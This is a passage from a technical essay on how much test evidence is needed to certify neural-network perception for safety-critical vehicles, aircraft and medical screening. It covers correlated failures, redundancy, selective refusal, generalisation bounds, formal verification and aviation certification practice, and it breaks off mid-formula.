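The derivation starts from the hazard that the crew get no alert. The pilot should see the sign anyway, so safety engineers class this failure as minor and allow it 10⁻³ times per flight hour, or 4 × 10⁻³ times in an average four-hour flight. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to the hazard, and divide the limit among those failures. They allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the network misses. An average flight passes two signs, so the allowed probability of missing each one is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000.

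The system misses a sign if the network fails to detect it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the network misses the sign in a share p of images, independently from one image to the next, the probability of this is

Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12.

The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 12.4 percent. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 10 percent, at which the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. So the network can miss the sign in one image out of ten while the system still meets its limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

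If the developers required five detections instead of six, the permitted miss rate would rise further, to about 17 percent, but false detections would also trigger alerts more easily. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The formula is surprisingly lenient for stricter limits too. If a missing alert were catastrophic, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour divided in the same proportions, the formula would still allow the network to miss the sign in 1.6 percent of images. A limit a million times stricter would require a network only about eight times better, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of seven independent misses.

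Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network has to find the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction and the braking take up about 66 of those metres. The 12 images therefore come from little more than a second, and glare that hides the sign in the first will probably hide it in the last. For a network that misses the sign in 10 percent of images, the result depends almost entirely on how the misses are spread:

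| How the misses occur | Share of signs the system misses |
|---|---|
| Independently from image to image | 0.005% |
| 1% of misses are on signs the network never detects | about 0.1% |
| All misses are on signs the network never detects | 10% |
| Always in groups of exactly seven (worst case) | 17% |
| *Limit* | *0.02%* |

Pai defends the formula by saying that it only sets the requirement, and that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic image sequences. That is reasonable as long as they test whole approaches to signs. Pai also argues that random misses are worse than ideal behaviour but better than constant failure, so a network that meets the requirements will meet the limit. The table shows that meeting the requirement per image isn't enough to guarantee this. To meet the limit however the misses are spread, the network could miss the sign in at most 7/12 of 2 × 10⁻⁴,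 or about 0.012 percent of images. That is roughly a thousand times stricter than 12.4 percent.

Testing the whole function avoids the problem. About 15,000 approaches to signs without a missed alert would show at 95 percent confidence that the system meets its limit, and about 34,500 would show it at 99.9 percent. Pai calculates that measuring the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points, at 99.9 percent confidence, requires 26,393 independent images. Each image would have to come from a different approach, so the per-image test needs nearly as many approaches and still doesn't show how the misses are spread. The direct test is practical here only because the limit is loose. The catastrophic version would require 15 billion approaches.

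### Misses that persist

The same problem affects any system that relies on several images of the same object. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of images, and the car fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability that it fails to brake is 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Now suppose that 1 percent of the misses involve pedestrians whom the detector would miss in every image, perhaps because of an unusual coat. These people make up 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, of all pedestrians, so the car fails to brake about 1,600 times as often as it would if the misses were independent.

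Using more images doesn't help these pedestrians. With ten images, the calculation that assumes independent misses gives a miss rate of 10⁻¹³, but the real rate stays at 5 × 10⁻⁴. To reduce it to 3 × 10⁻⁷, the developers would have to ensure that no more than six in a million misses persist across images.

Combining images is still worthwhile because it removes the 99 percent of misses that don't persist. The developers can therefore tolerate a high miss rate per image, as long as persistent misses are very rare. They can measure the rate of persistent misses only by counting encounters with different pedestrians.

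### Why separate sensors fail together

A second sensor seems a better safeguard, since it doesn't depend on the same image. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both miss one obstacle in 10⁸. If 1 percent of each sensor's failures are shared, the two sensors both miss one obstacle in a million, a hundred times as many. Adding a third sensor that shares those failures would leave the rate at one in a million.

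The sensors don't need a common part or a common bug for this to happen. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that programs developed entirely separately will tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed detector fails on input x. One detector fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the operating conditions. Two detectors developed separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on average they fail together with probability

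E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both detectors fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 percent of scenes are foggy, and each detector fails on 1 percent of those and on no others. Each then fails on one scene in 10,000. If failures were independent across all scenes, both would fail on one in 100 million. But if they are independent only within the fog, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01² of scenes, or one in a million.

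Littlewood and Miller extended the argument in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If a(x) and b(x) are the two difficulties, the probability of a joint failure is

E[ab] = E[a] E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The covariance can be negative, in which case two different sensors fail together less often than independent ones would. If a camera fails only in low sun and a radar only under steel bridges, and the two conditions never coincide, the sensors never fail together. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensor instead of adding a second camera. But heavy snow can impair a camera and a laser scanner at once, and two networks trained on the same labels can learn to miss the same people.

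Testers can't avoid the large test that Butler and Finelli described for redundant programs if they measure independence separately. They could look only at the obstacles that the camera misses and check how many the radar also misses. For a joint rate of 10⁻⁸, the radar may miss at most one in 10,000 of those obstacles, and showing that takes about 30,000 camera failures. If the camera fails once in 10,000 demands, the testers need 300 million demands to collect that many failures, as many as for a direct test of the joint rate.

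A weaker claim needs proportionally less data. Showing that at most 1 percent of camera failures are shared takes about 300 camera failures, which would take three million demands to observe. That result supports a joint failure rate of about one in a million, but the same three million demands would also have shown that rate directly.

Records from ordinary use can make redundant sensors look more reliable than they are, because the log reveals a missed obstacle only when the sensors' outputs differ. If both sensors miss an obstacle, both report a clear track, and nobody learns of the error unless there is an accident or someone checks the scene in another way.

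### The case for a driverless freight train

*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) relies on redundancy to argue that driverless freight trains on open track could already be certified. The train uses neural networks only to interpret sensor data. Conventional software, which engineers can check by established methods, decides when to slow down or stop.

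Their obstacle detector has three subsystems with two channels each. The train continues only if all three subsystems agree; otherwise it enters a safe state. They calculate that, even if every sensor is a camera, undetected obstacles would cause a dangerous situation less than once in 10⁷ hours, which meets safety integrity level 3. They suggest adding radar, laser or infrared sensors to reduce the rate further.

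The calculation assumes that the redundant channels fail independently. If three subsystems each missed one obstacle in 1,000 independently, all three would miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. If 1 percent of the misses were common to all three, the rate would be one in 100,000, or 10,000 times higher. Three cameras on the front of one train image the same dark object through the same fog, so a shared fraction of 1 percent seems easily possible.

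Peleska and colleagues restrict the claim to trains running at up to 120 kilometres an hour, because they found no reliable published failure rates for camera-based detection at higher speeds. They considered driverless high-speed passenger trains on open track impossible to certify in 2023. Their model leaves some probabilities as variables so engineers can insert measured values later. The result is therefore best read as describing what the components would have to achieve.

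To measure the networks' error rates, they propose a statistical test based on a mathematical analysis of each network's layers. The analysis divides all possible images into classes that the network processes in similar ways. They then test images from these classes and calculate an upper confidence limit for the remaining error probability. This gives better assurance that the test has exercised the whole network than randomly chosen photographs would. To turn the results into an error rate for a railway line, testers must still know how often each class occurs there. Testing each network separately also does not show how many errors the networks share.

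Requiring all three subsystems to agree that the track is clear increases false alarms. If each subsystem wrongly reports an obstacle once every 1,000 hours, the train stops needlessly about once every 333 hours. A freight operator may accept that, because a stationary train is usually safe.

### From detection rates to crash rates

A missed detection that may be harmless at 200 metres can cause a crash at 30 metres. Engineers can account for this with a probabilistic model of the whole vehicle in which the chance of detecting an obstacle depends on its distance. The measured chances are uncertain, and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) carries that uncertainty through to the model's result.

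Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distance to the obstacle into short ranges and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. To have 95 percent confidence that all the intervals hold at once, with 40 ranges, each interval needs 99.875 percent confidence. The detection rate also changes within a range as the car gets closer, so they estimate this change by fitting a smooth curve to the data and widen each interval to account for it. Software then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of stopping in time consistent with all the intervals.

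They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an automatic braking system and the detector YOLO11. They built the model from 181,000 images collected during 500 slow approaches to a parked car. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs, each starting 50 metres away at 20 metres a second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The 95 percent interval for the true crash probability was 62 to 70 percent.

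The model's range contained this result whatever the width of the distance ranges. Without the widening for changes within a distance range, it did so only when the distance ranges were narrow. A model built from the measured detection rates alone, as in earlier work, never contained it. Ignoring the uncertainty in the vision component therefore gave a wrong answer about the car, even with 181,000 images.

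The method doesn't protect against persistent misses, however. The model assumes that each detection depends only on the car's current state, such as its distance and speed. If the interval for the miss rate runs from 4 to 6 percent, the model's estimate of the chance of five misses in a row is below 1 in a million, but persistent misses could raise the true probability to 1 in 2,000. The intervals also assume that the images are independent, although more than 300 came from each approach and the obstacle was always the same red Toyota.

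A model of this kind can easily leave out a rare error, as an earlier study shows. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) modelled an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The study used 11,108 images to estimate how often the network misjudges the aircraft's position and heading, but its confidence intervals for the whole system left out every type of error that had not occurred in the data. One of these was mistaking a turn in one direction for a turn in the other. This error did not occur in any of the 2,101 images of aircraft turned in the first direction, which shows only that its rate is below about 0.14 percent. The calculation was also slow and could not get beyond four steps of the model in two hours.

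### Refusing uncertain images

A system can also lower its error rate by giving a person the images it is most likely to get wrong. Developers choose the uncertainty threshold for this on some images and test it on others, as Patel and Jung did for laser detections.

Only accepted images count towards the test, so if the system accepts one image in five, the testers have to collect five times as many.

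Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, apply this to breast cancer screening. Their program dismisses the X-rays least likely to show cancer and leaves the rest to radiologists. A screening case contains several images, and the program dismisses it only if every image scores below the threshold. They treated each case as the independent unit. They chose the threshold on 20 percent of the cases, aiming to leave at least 98 percent of cancers to the radiologists, and tested it on the other 80 percent.

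On data from a Canadian screening programme, the software dismissed 19.74 percent of 4,797 cases, or about 947. At 99 percent confidence, the cancer rate among dismissed cases was at most 0.70 percent, which is the bound that results from finding one cancer in 947 cases. On a larger collection from the United States and Australia, the software dismissed 14.31 percent of cases, and the upper bound was 1.06 percent.

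These bounds describe the dismissed cases. A patient with cancer would care more about how many cancers the program dismisses, and the evidence on that is much weaker. In the Canadian test, the program dismissed one of 119 cancers, which gives an upper bound of 3.9 percent on the share of cancers dismissed, at 95 percent confidence. So the test doesn't show that the program keeps 98 percent of cancers. Showing that would take at least 149 cancers with none dismissed. The threshold depended on just 30 cancers.

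Shafie and colleagues trained five networks, each on a different part of the data, and pooled their results, so the bounds describe a mixture of five networks rather than a single network that a clinic could install. They also trained one network on the American and Australian cases, chose a new threshold on Canadian data, and tested it on the Canadian cases. It dismissed 12.95 percent of them, and the upper bound was 1.06 percent.

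The number of labelled images available for calibration strongly affects how many images a system must refuse. In the *ShiftGuard* experiment, a network sorted small photographs into ten classes and got 7.1 percent of them wrong. To limit the error rate on accepted images to 5 percent, the network could accept 71 percent of images using the best uncertainty score calibrated on 250 labelled images, and 85 percent with 1,000. A score based on an image's distance from the typical example of its class gave no usable threshold with 250 or 500 labelled images.

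In that experiment, refusing to answer the half of the images it was least certain about cut the network's error rate by a factor of 44, to 8 errors in 5,000. That is still 1,600 times a limit of 10⁻⁶. The network gave some wrong answers with very high confidence, and a confidence threshold can't remove those without removing nearly all its other answers.

If the guarantee has to hold separately for many groups of patients or types of road, the total number of accepted examples needed becomes large. Priye and colleagues calculate that with a true error rate of 5 percent and a limit of 10 percent, 500 groups need 600 accepted examples each, or 300,000 in total.

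A threshold can also stop working when conditions change. Priye and colleagues tested this on a program that sorts written customer requests, with a target of 90 percent accuracy among the answers it accepts. When 30 percent of requests fell outside its categories, only 75 percent of the accepted answers were correct. Correcting for the new mix restored the accuracy, but the program then accepted fewer than half of the requests. In another test, they changed how often the program's answers were right without changing the requests. After a 10 percent change, recalibration made the program refuse every request. When the change was 2.5 percent, 2,000 checks detected it only about 11 percent of the time.

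### When refusal is no safe option

Refusal works well in screening because a radiologist can read the X-ray later. A car at motorway speed has to do something within a second, and continuing, braking hard and handing control to an inattentive driver are all dangerous. An aircraft can abandon a landing while it is high enough, but this gets harder closer to the ground.

The limit must therefore cover refused images as well as accepted ones. If a system refuses a share r of images, makes dangerous errors on a share e of those it accepts, and causes harm in a share h of refusals, the total rate of harm per image is

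(1 − r) e + r h.

Suppose a car takes 30 images a second, its network refuses one in a million, and the car makes an emergency stop each time. It will stop about once every nine hours. If one stop in 1,000 causes a collision, refusals will cause about 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour, even if the network makes no errors on the images it accepts. That rate is a thousand times the upper limit for safety integrity level 3.

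An object detector can make an error by refusing to decide, because if the software discards an uncertain detection of a pedestrian, the car behaves as though nobody were there. A safer design treats the uncertain detection as a possible pedestrian and slows the car, but the developers then have to set a limit on needless braking.

Some systems take another picture when a check rejects the first. In the aircraft taxiing system that Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled, the check rejects 17.9 percent of images, which raises the share of correct headings from 70 to 76 percent. The system aborts if too many images in a row fail the check. If the limit is ten, the model gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ that ten successive images all fail, because it assumes that the attempts are independent. If low sun caused the first rejection, the next nine images would probably fail too, and the aircraft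 would abort far more often than the model predicts.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

Uncertainty scores are least trustworthy for images unlike any in the training data. Developers sometimes add a separate detector for such images, so the system can refuse them or leave its operational design domain safely. This detector also makes mistakes, so a safety argument that relies on it has to include its error rate.

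Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector misses a fraction m of these. In the worst case, the network gets every missed image wrong, which adds m/1,000 to the error rate. Keeping the error rate within 10⁻⁶ then requires m to be at most one in 1,000, even if the network makes no other errors. Showing that m is this low takes a test on about 3,000 unfamiliar images in which the detector misses none.

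That is a manageable number, but the images have to be a fair sample of the unfamiliar scenes the system will meet, and developers can't easily collect scenes they haven't thought of. If they use pictures from another collection, a perfect result shows only that the detector recognises pictures of that kind. The *ShiftGuard* experiment included no unfamiliar images, so its acceptance rates don't show how the method would handle them.

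Developers also need to measure how often the detector rejects ordinary images, because each rejection carries the risk of a refusal. They should test the detector and the network together, because if both use the same internal features, the network may mistake an image for an empty road and the detector may accept the same image as familiar. A simpler instrument is easier to defend where it can do the job. A thermometer and a satellite positioning receiver can keep a car out of freezing weather and unmapped towns without interpreting images, and engineers can measure their failure rates separately.

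## Can mathematical guarantees about the network replace test data?

The tests described so far use only the network's answers to images, but developers can also read every weight (adjustable number) in the network and know which images they trained it on. A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on the true error rate, calculated from the training images and a measure of how much training changed the network. *Formal verification* proves that the network has some property for every input in a region, without running it on each one. Neither can yet replace a large test of a vision system when the error rate must be below a limit such as 10⁻⁶, though proofs can save a lot of testing when the inputs are simpler than images.

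### Bounds from the training images

A network that makes no errors on its training images may have memorised them. Training in effect tries an enormous number of settings on the same images and keeps one that fits. When testers try k candidate systems on the same images, a zero-failure test needs about ln(k/δ)/L images to show with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below L. A generalisation bound extends this correction for multiple candidates to every network that training could have produced.

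The *PAC-Bayes bound* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") does this with two probability distributions over the network's weights. Developers choose the first, π, before they see the data. After training they choose the second, ρ, which is usually a narrow cloud around the trained weights. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ is from π and serves as the complexity term. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), includes a version known as Seeger's bound. For n independent training images, with probability at least 1 − δ,

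kl(q‖p) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Here q is the average error rate on the training images of networks drawn from ρ, p is their true average error rate, and

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The upper bound is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. If the networks make no training errors, q is zero and the left side becomes −ln(1 − p), which is very close to p when p is small. The upper bound is then about [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n. For a held-out test without errors, it is about ln(1/δ)/n, so the two bounds differ only in the numerator.

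Suppose a network has a million weights, and both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation for each weight. The complexity term is then half the sum of the squared shifts, measured in standard deviations. If training moves every weight by a tenth of a standard deviation, the term is 5,000. For a limit of 10⁻⁶ at 95 percent confidence, the number of images needed without an error is:

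| Method | Images |
|---|---|
| Held-out test | 3 million |
| PAC-Bayes, complexity 0 | about 12 million |
| PAC-Bayes, complexity 100 | about 110 million |
| PAC-Bayes, complexity 5,000 | about 5 billion |
| PAC-Bayes, complexity 1 million | about 1 trillion |

With 60,000 training images, a common size for a small benchmark, a complexity of 5,000 would support an upper bound of only 8 percent.

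Developers can make the complexity term much smaller by choosing π after training on part of the data. If the rest of the training barely changes the weights, the term is close to zero. But the images used to choose π no longer count towards n, and this method uses the remaining images less efficiently than a held-out test would. Developers can still train on those remaining images, however, which may matter in a medical study with a few hundred patients and a loose limit.

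The bound also applies to the average error rate of networks drawn at random from ρ, but a car runs only one network. At most a tenth of the networks can have an error rate above ten times the average, and the installed network could be one of them.

### What the aviation studies found

EASA began looking into guarantees for neural networks together with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Their 2020 study used the example of a camera system that guides a landing aircraft. It considered how a guarantee about the network's performance on unseen images would fit into a safety assessment, alongside monitoring during flight and filtering the network's outputs.

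A second project, in 2020 and 2021, dealt with a system that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, stress that a guarantee can be lost when engineers move a network from the development computer to the aircraft. To make the network run faster, they may round its weights or rearrange its calculations, which strictly speaking produces a different network. Cima and colleagues also call it an essential prerequisite that inputs in flight follow the distribution identified during development.

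Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the most detailed trial of the bounds in MLEAP, a two-year project that ended in 2024. They calculated nine bounds for each of six networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Most of the bounds limit the gap between the average loss on training images and on new ones, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3.

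After training, the 54 values of the bounds ranged from 1.2 to 147, while the gap measured on held-out images was at most 0.4. The bounds were also a doubtful guide to choosing a network. Most were lower for networks with fewer weights, which made the smallest fully connected network look best, but a larger one did better on validation images.

The researchers then designed a network with only about 425,000 weights to get tighter bounds. One bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Together with the training loss, it limited the average loss on new images to about 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 37 percent. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images fell from 91 to 89 percent, and those images alone were enough to measure it to within about 0.6 percentage points. Another bound fell to 0.54, but its theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not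 true of neural networks.

The MLEAP consortium also tried the bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones. The bounds could be tight for relatively small networks but were uninformative for deep ones. The researchers ended up relying on what they call a "bundle of clues" about performance on new data.

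They had turned to generalisation bounds partly because a held-out test seemed to need too many images. They calculated that measuring an error rate to within 10⁻⁴ at 99 percent confidence takes 265 million test images. The number is so large because their formula has to work for any error rate, including 50 percent. If a system makes no errors on about 46,000 test images, that is enough to show, at the same confidence, that its error rate is at most 10⁻⁴.

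Unrepresentative images are a problem for generalisation bounds too. If some kind of image is W times as common in use as in the training conditions, the bound has to be multiplied by W, as for a held-out test. The mismatch may well be worse for training data, because developers deliberately add difficult and rare images to help the network learn, and the training set is then no longer a random sample of any population.

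MLEAP had this problem when it enlarged Fashion-MNIST with rotated and shifted copies. The loss on unchanged test images was lowest with 100,000 training images, 40,000 of them copies, and rose as more copies were added. EASA's report attributes the rise to a training set that no longer resembled the test set. The copies are also not independent, so counting them in n would make a bound look tighter than it is.

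### Proofs about a single image

Formal verification of vision networks usually concerns *local robustness*, which means that the network gives the same answer for every image within a permitted range of changes to one original image. The range might be up to two brightness steps out of 256 in every colour value. A colour image of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels has 4.32 million values, so the number of images in that range has about three million digits. Nobody could test them all, but software can sometimes prove that the answer is the same for all of them.

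One method translates the network into equations and inequalities, then uses a solver to search the range for an image to which the network gives a different answer. If the solver shows that none exists, this proves the claim. In many networks each unit is either off or passes its input on, and the solver may have to consider both cases for every unit whose state isn't fixed. A hundred such units allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is why the method has trouble with large networks.

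*Abstract interpretation* instead tracks ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b and replaces negative results with zero. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The software repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for anything else, the answer can't change.

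The ranges tend to become too wide, because a simple range doesn't record that two values always rise and fall together. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean the network is unstable. More detailed descriptions of the possible values give narrower ranges but take longer to compute. *MLEAP*, the summary of the same project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, describes this as an inherent trade-off between precision and the size of network the method can handle.

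Even a successful proof shows only that the network's answer is stable. A network that reports an empty road for every image is stable. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every altered version the proof covers.

The permitted range is also tiny compared with the differences between real images. If camera noise changes each colour value by about one brightness step, two photographs of the same motionless scene would differ by more than two steps in hundreds of thousands of their 4.32 million values. So a proof around the first photograph wouldn't cover the second, let alone a photograph of the same pedestrian a metre further on. Even proofs around a million images would leave practically every new image uncovered.

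Testers can still draw conclusions about new images if they choose the original ones at random from the operating conditions. If the network is right on three million such images and software proves its answer stable around each, then testers can be 95 percent confident that the network's answer would be wrong or lack a stability proof for at most one new image in a million. The proofs extend the result to cover stability, but they don't reduce the number of images needed.

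Mathematical guarantees do replace some other testing. Testers can check whether noise changes the network's answer by adding random noise to each image many times, but they might miss a pattern that changes it. A proof covers every pattern in the specified range. Engineers can also treat a change such as brightness as a single variable and try to prove that the answer stays the same over a range that includes changes large enough for a person to notice.

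### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives a similar guarantee for networks too large for a solver. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies only to this voting procedure, so the product has to use the same procedure. With 100 copies per image and 30 images a second, a car would have to run the network 3,000 times a second.

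Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote cannot change for any image within a distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. The theorem holds for any network, however large, because it uses nothing about the network except p.

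Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from the noisy copies and takes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound. A typical choice is 100,000 copies with an error probability of 0.1 percent. If all 100,000 get the same answer, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the certified distance is 3.8σ. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1 and heavy noise of σ = 0.5, that distance is 1.9.

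In the large colour image, a distance of 1.9 is enough to switch three of the 4.32 million values from black to white. The two photographs of the motionless scene would be about 11.5 apart, so this certificate wouldn't cover the second photograph either.

Each certificate is also a statistical estimate that may be wrong. At an error probability of 0.1 percent, a million certificates could include 1,000 false ones on average. To be 95 percent confident that all million are valid, the tester has to lower the error probability of each to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Certifying the same distance then takes about 243,000 copies per image, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ runs of the network in total, which is about nine months at 10,000 runs a second.

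That takes a lot of computation, but the statistics are sound because the computer draws the noise independently from a distribution the tester has chosen. Nobody has to label the copies, either. Testers have neither advantage when they sample road scenes.

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

To prove that a detector is correct, not merely stable, engineers would need a mathematical statement of which arrays of colour values contain a pedestrian. They train networks on examples because they have no such statement. If they could write one that covered every coat, posture, shadow and half-hidden figure, they could use it as the detector instead of the network.

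The examples don't define exactly what counts as a pedestrian either. The annotators who rechecked KITTI's driving images disagreed about which small or half-hidden figures were pedestrians. A proof would need a definition that covers all these disputed cases in advance.

Collision avoidance for drones is much easier to specify. In MLEAP's example, a network has to reproduce a table that gives the right manoeuvre for each combination of quantities such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed. Engineers can state the permitted range of each input and what the network should do within those ranges, so they can try to prove that a property holds for all valid inputs. MLEAP considers this much harder when a single input, such as one pixel, has no meaning of its own.

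Engineers could define a pedestrian scene through a simulator's settings. They might then try to prove that the network finds a simulated person at every distance between 10 and 50 metres. The proof would hold only for rendered images, so testers would still have to measure how much these differ from real ones.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

A partial proof can still reduce the testing needed. Suppose engineers prove that a system is right in all but a share w of its operating conditions. If its error rate within that share is r, the overall error rate is wr, so testers only have to show that r is at most L/w. At 95 percent confidence this takes

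n ≈ 3w/L

test cases without an error, all drawn at random from the unproved share. With w = 0.01 and a limit of 10⁻⁶, the test shrinks from three million cases to 30,000. If w is below the limit, no test is needed at all.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* develops this method for ordinary software. In one example, a safety monitor receives whole numbers, with small ones much more common than large ones. A solver proves that the monitor behaves correctly for every input below 50, which covers 99.43 percent of use. The remaining condition is too complicated for the solver, so the method tests only inputs of 50 or more. Each of those tests gives 176 times as much information as a test on an input drawn from the full range.

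In experiments with rare failures, the combined method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than sampling alone. On 126 small programs from a software verification competition, it found the exact rate for 59, which sampling can't do, but its typical interval was wider than the one from sampling alone. All of these programs work with whole numbers, and the method assumes that the input distribution is known exactly.

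This assumption also lets the computer generate inputs directly from the unproved region, which a camera can't do. If that region makes up 1 percent of use, testers who need 30,000 random images from it have to record about three million and use software to pick out the ones that no proof covers. They label only 1 percent of the images but still have to record all of them, unless they can stage the unproved conditions realistically.

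The fraction of images that no proof covers, w, is comparatively easy to measure if software can check whether a proof covers an image. If about 30,000 of three million random recordings were uncovered, testers could estimate w as 0.01, to within about 1 percent of its value. If they instead guessed 0.01 and w was really 0.03, their upper bound on the error rate would be a third of what it should be.

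Getting w down to 0.01 is hard for a camera. Proofs about images close to individual photographs don't cover a second photograph of the same scene, so w is practically 1 and the test has to be as large as before. The method would become useful for vision if engineers could prove that the network answers correctly across whole families of real scenes, but that requires the specification that nobody can write.

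Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, ask for less than a proof. They consider it unrealistic to expect a network to withstand every possible change to every input, and unnecessary, since every practical use tolerates some risk. Their model instead estimates the share of inputs in a small region that the network gets wrong, and takes account of how often inputs from that region occur in use. If region i makes up a share qᵢ of use and the network is wrong on a share uᵢ of it, the overall error rate is

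Σ qᵢ uᵢ.

They keep each region small enough that all its inputs should have the same correct answer. The label of one image then applies to its whole region, so the software can test many variations without anyone labelling them. Dong and colleagues tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, among other cases.

For images, the number of regions quickly becomes enormous. Dividing each pixel of a Fashion-MNIST picture into just dark and light gives 2⁷⁸⁴ regions, or about 10²³⁶. Testers can examine only a few and have to make assumptions about the rest. Without such assumptions, they would need about three million random images to show that the unexamined regions make up less than a millionth of use, just as for unlisted conditions.

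Dong and colleagues also see their model as a source of prior knowledge for Bayesian assessments of a vehicle's operating record. This use is more modest and more plausible, because the assessor can state how much confidence the evidence deserves. An assessor who was already 90 percent sure that the error rate was below 10⁻⁸ would need roughly half as much testing to show that it was below 10⁻⁶. But that 90 percent would have to include a judgement about all the regions nobody had examined, and tests of variations on known images provide little evidence about those.

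## What evidence do regulators and developers accept in practice?

Aviation authorities have approved aircraft software for more than forty years without requiring a measured failure rate. They rely on evidence about how developers wrote and checked the program, and they are now adapting this approach to neural networks. Carmakers and medical regulators depend more on counts of observed outcomes, though they seldom ask for the upper bounds needed to show that a failure rate is below a very low limit.

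### Why aviation software has no failure rate

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It assigns each program a level based on the worst consequence its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. Higher levels have more objectives, with 71 at level A compared with 26 at level D. At the higher levels, for example, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and show that their tests have run every part of that code.

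The committee that wrote the standard added that a software level does not imply a failure rate. A safety engineer therefore can't enter 10⁻⁹ in a fault tree just because the software is level A.

The argument for this rule is that nobody can measure such a rate. Butler and Finelli calculated that the necessary tests would take thousands or millions of years. A developer who had to supply a number would therefore probably get it by making a convenient assumption, such as that failures are independent. An auditor can at least check whether the developer has traced every requirement.

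The argument against leaving software out of the calculation is that software does fail, and the aircraft's safety depends on how often. Leaving it out in effect gives it a failure probability of zero. As Littlewood and Strigini noted, a failure probability can be meaningful even if nobody can verify it, and engineers don't agree on how much a strict process improves reliability. Airliners with level A software have a good safety record, but engineers wrote that software line by line and other engineers could read it.

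Much of what made the process convincing doesn't apply to neural networks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that they have no low-level design to trace from the requirements, because training and weights replace source code. Test coverage also loses its meaning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every image exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage.

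*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also blames a lack of determinism, which is a weaker argument. As Bezzecchi and colleagues put it, a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but their logic comes from correlations in the training data rather than from written requirements.

### What EASA asks for

EASA set out its expectations in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance and not yet law, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, but excludes networks that keep learning in service. Its central idea is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to justify confidence that developers have corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on new inputs.

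The paper has an objective on "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The applicant chooses a tolerated gap ε between the error on the training data and the error in operation, and has to show that

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. This is a demand for performance with a stated confidence, and it is the closest EASA comes to asking for a confidence interval. Applicants define the acceptable levels for their various metrics themselves, since these depend on the use.

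One formula that EASA offers limits the gap to

√( [d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n ),

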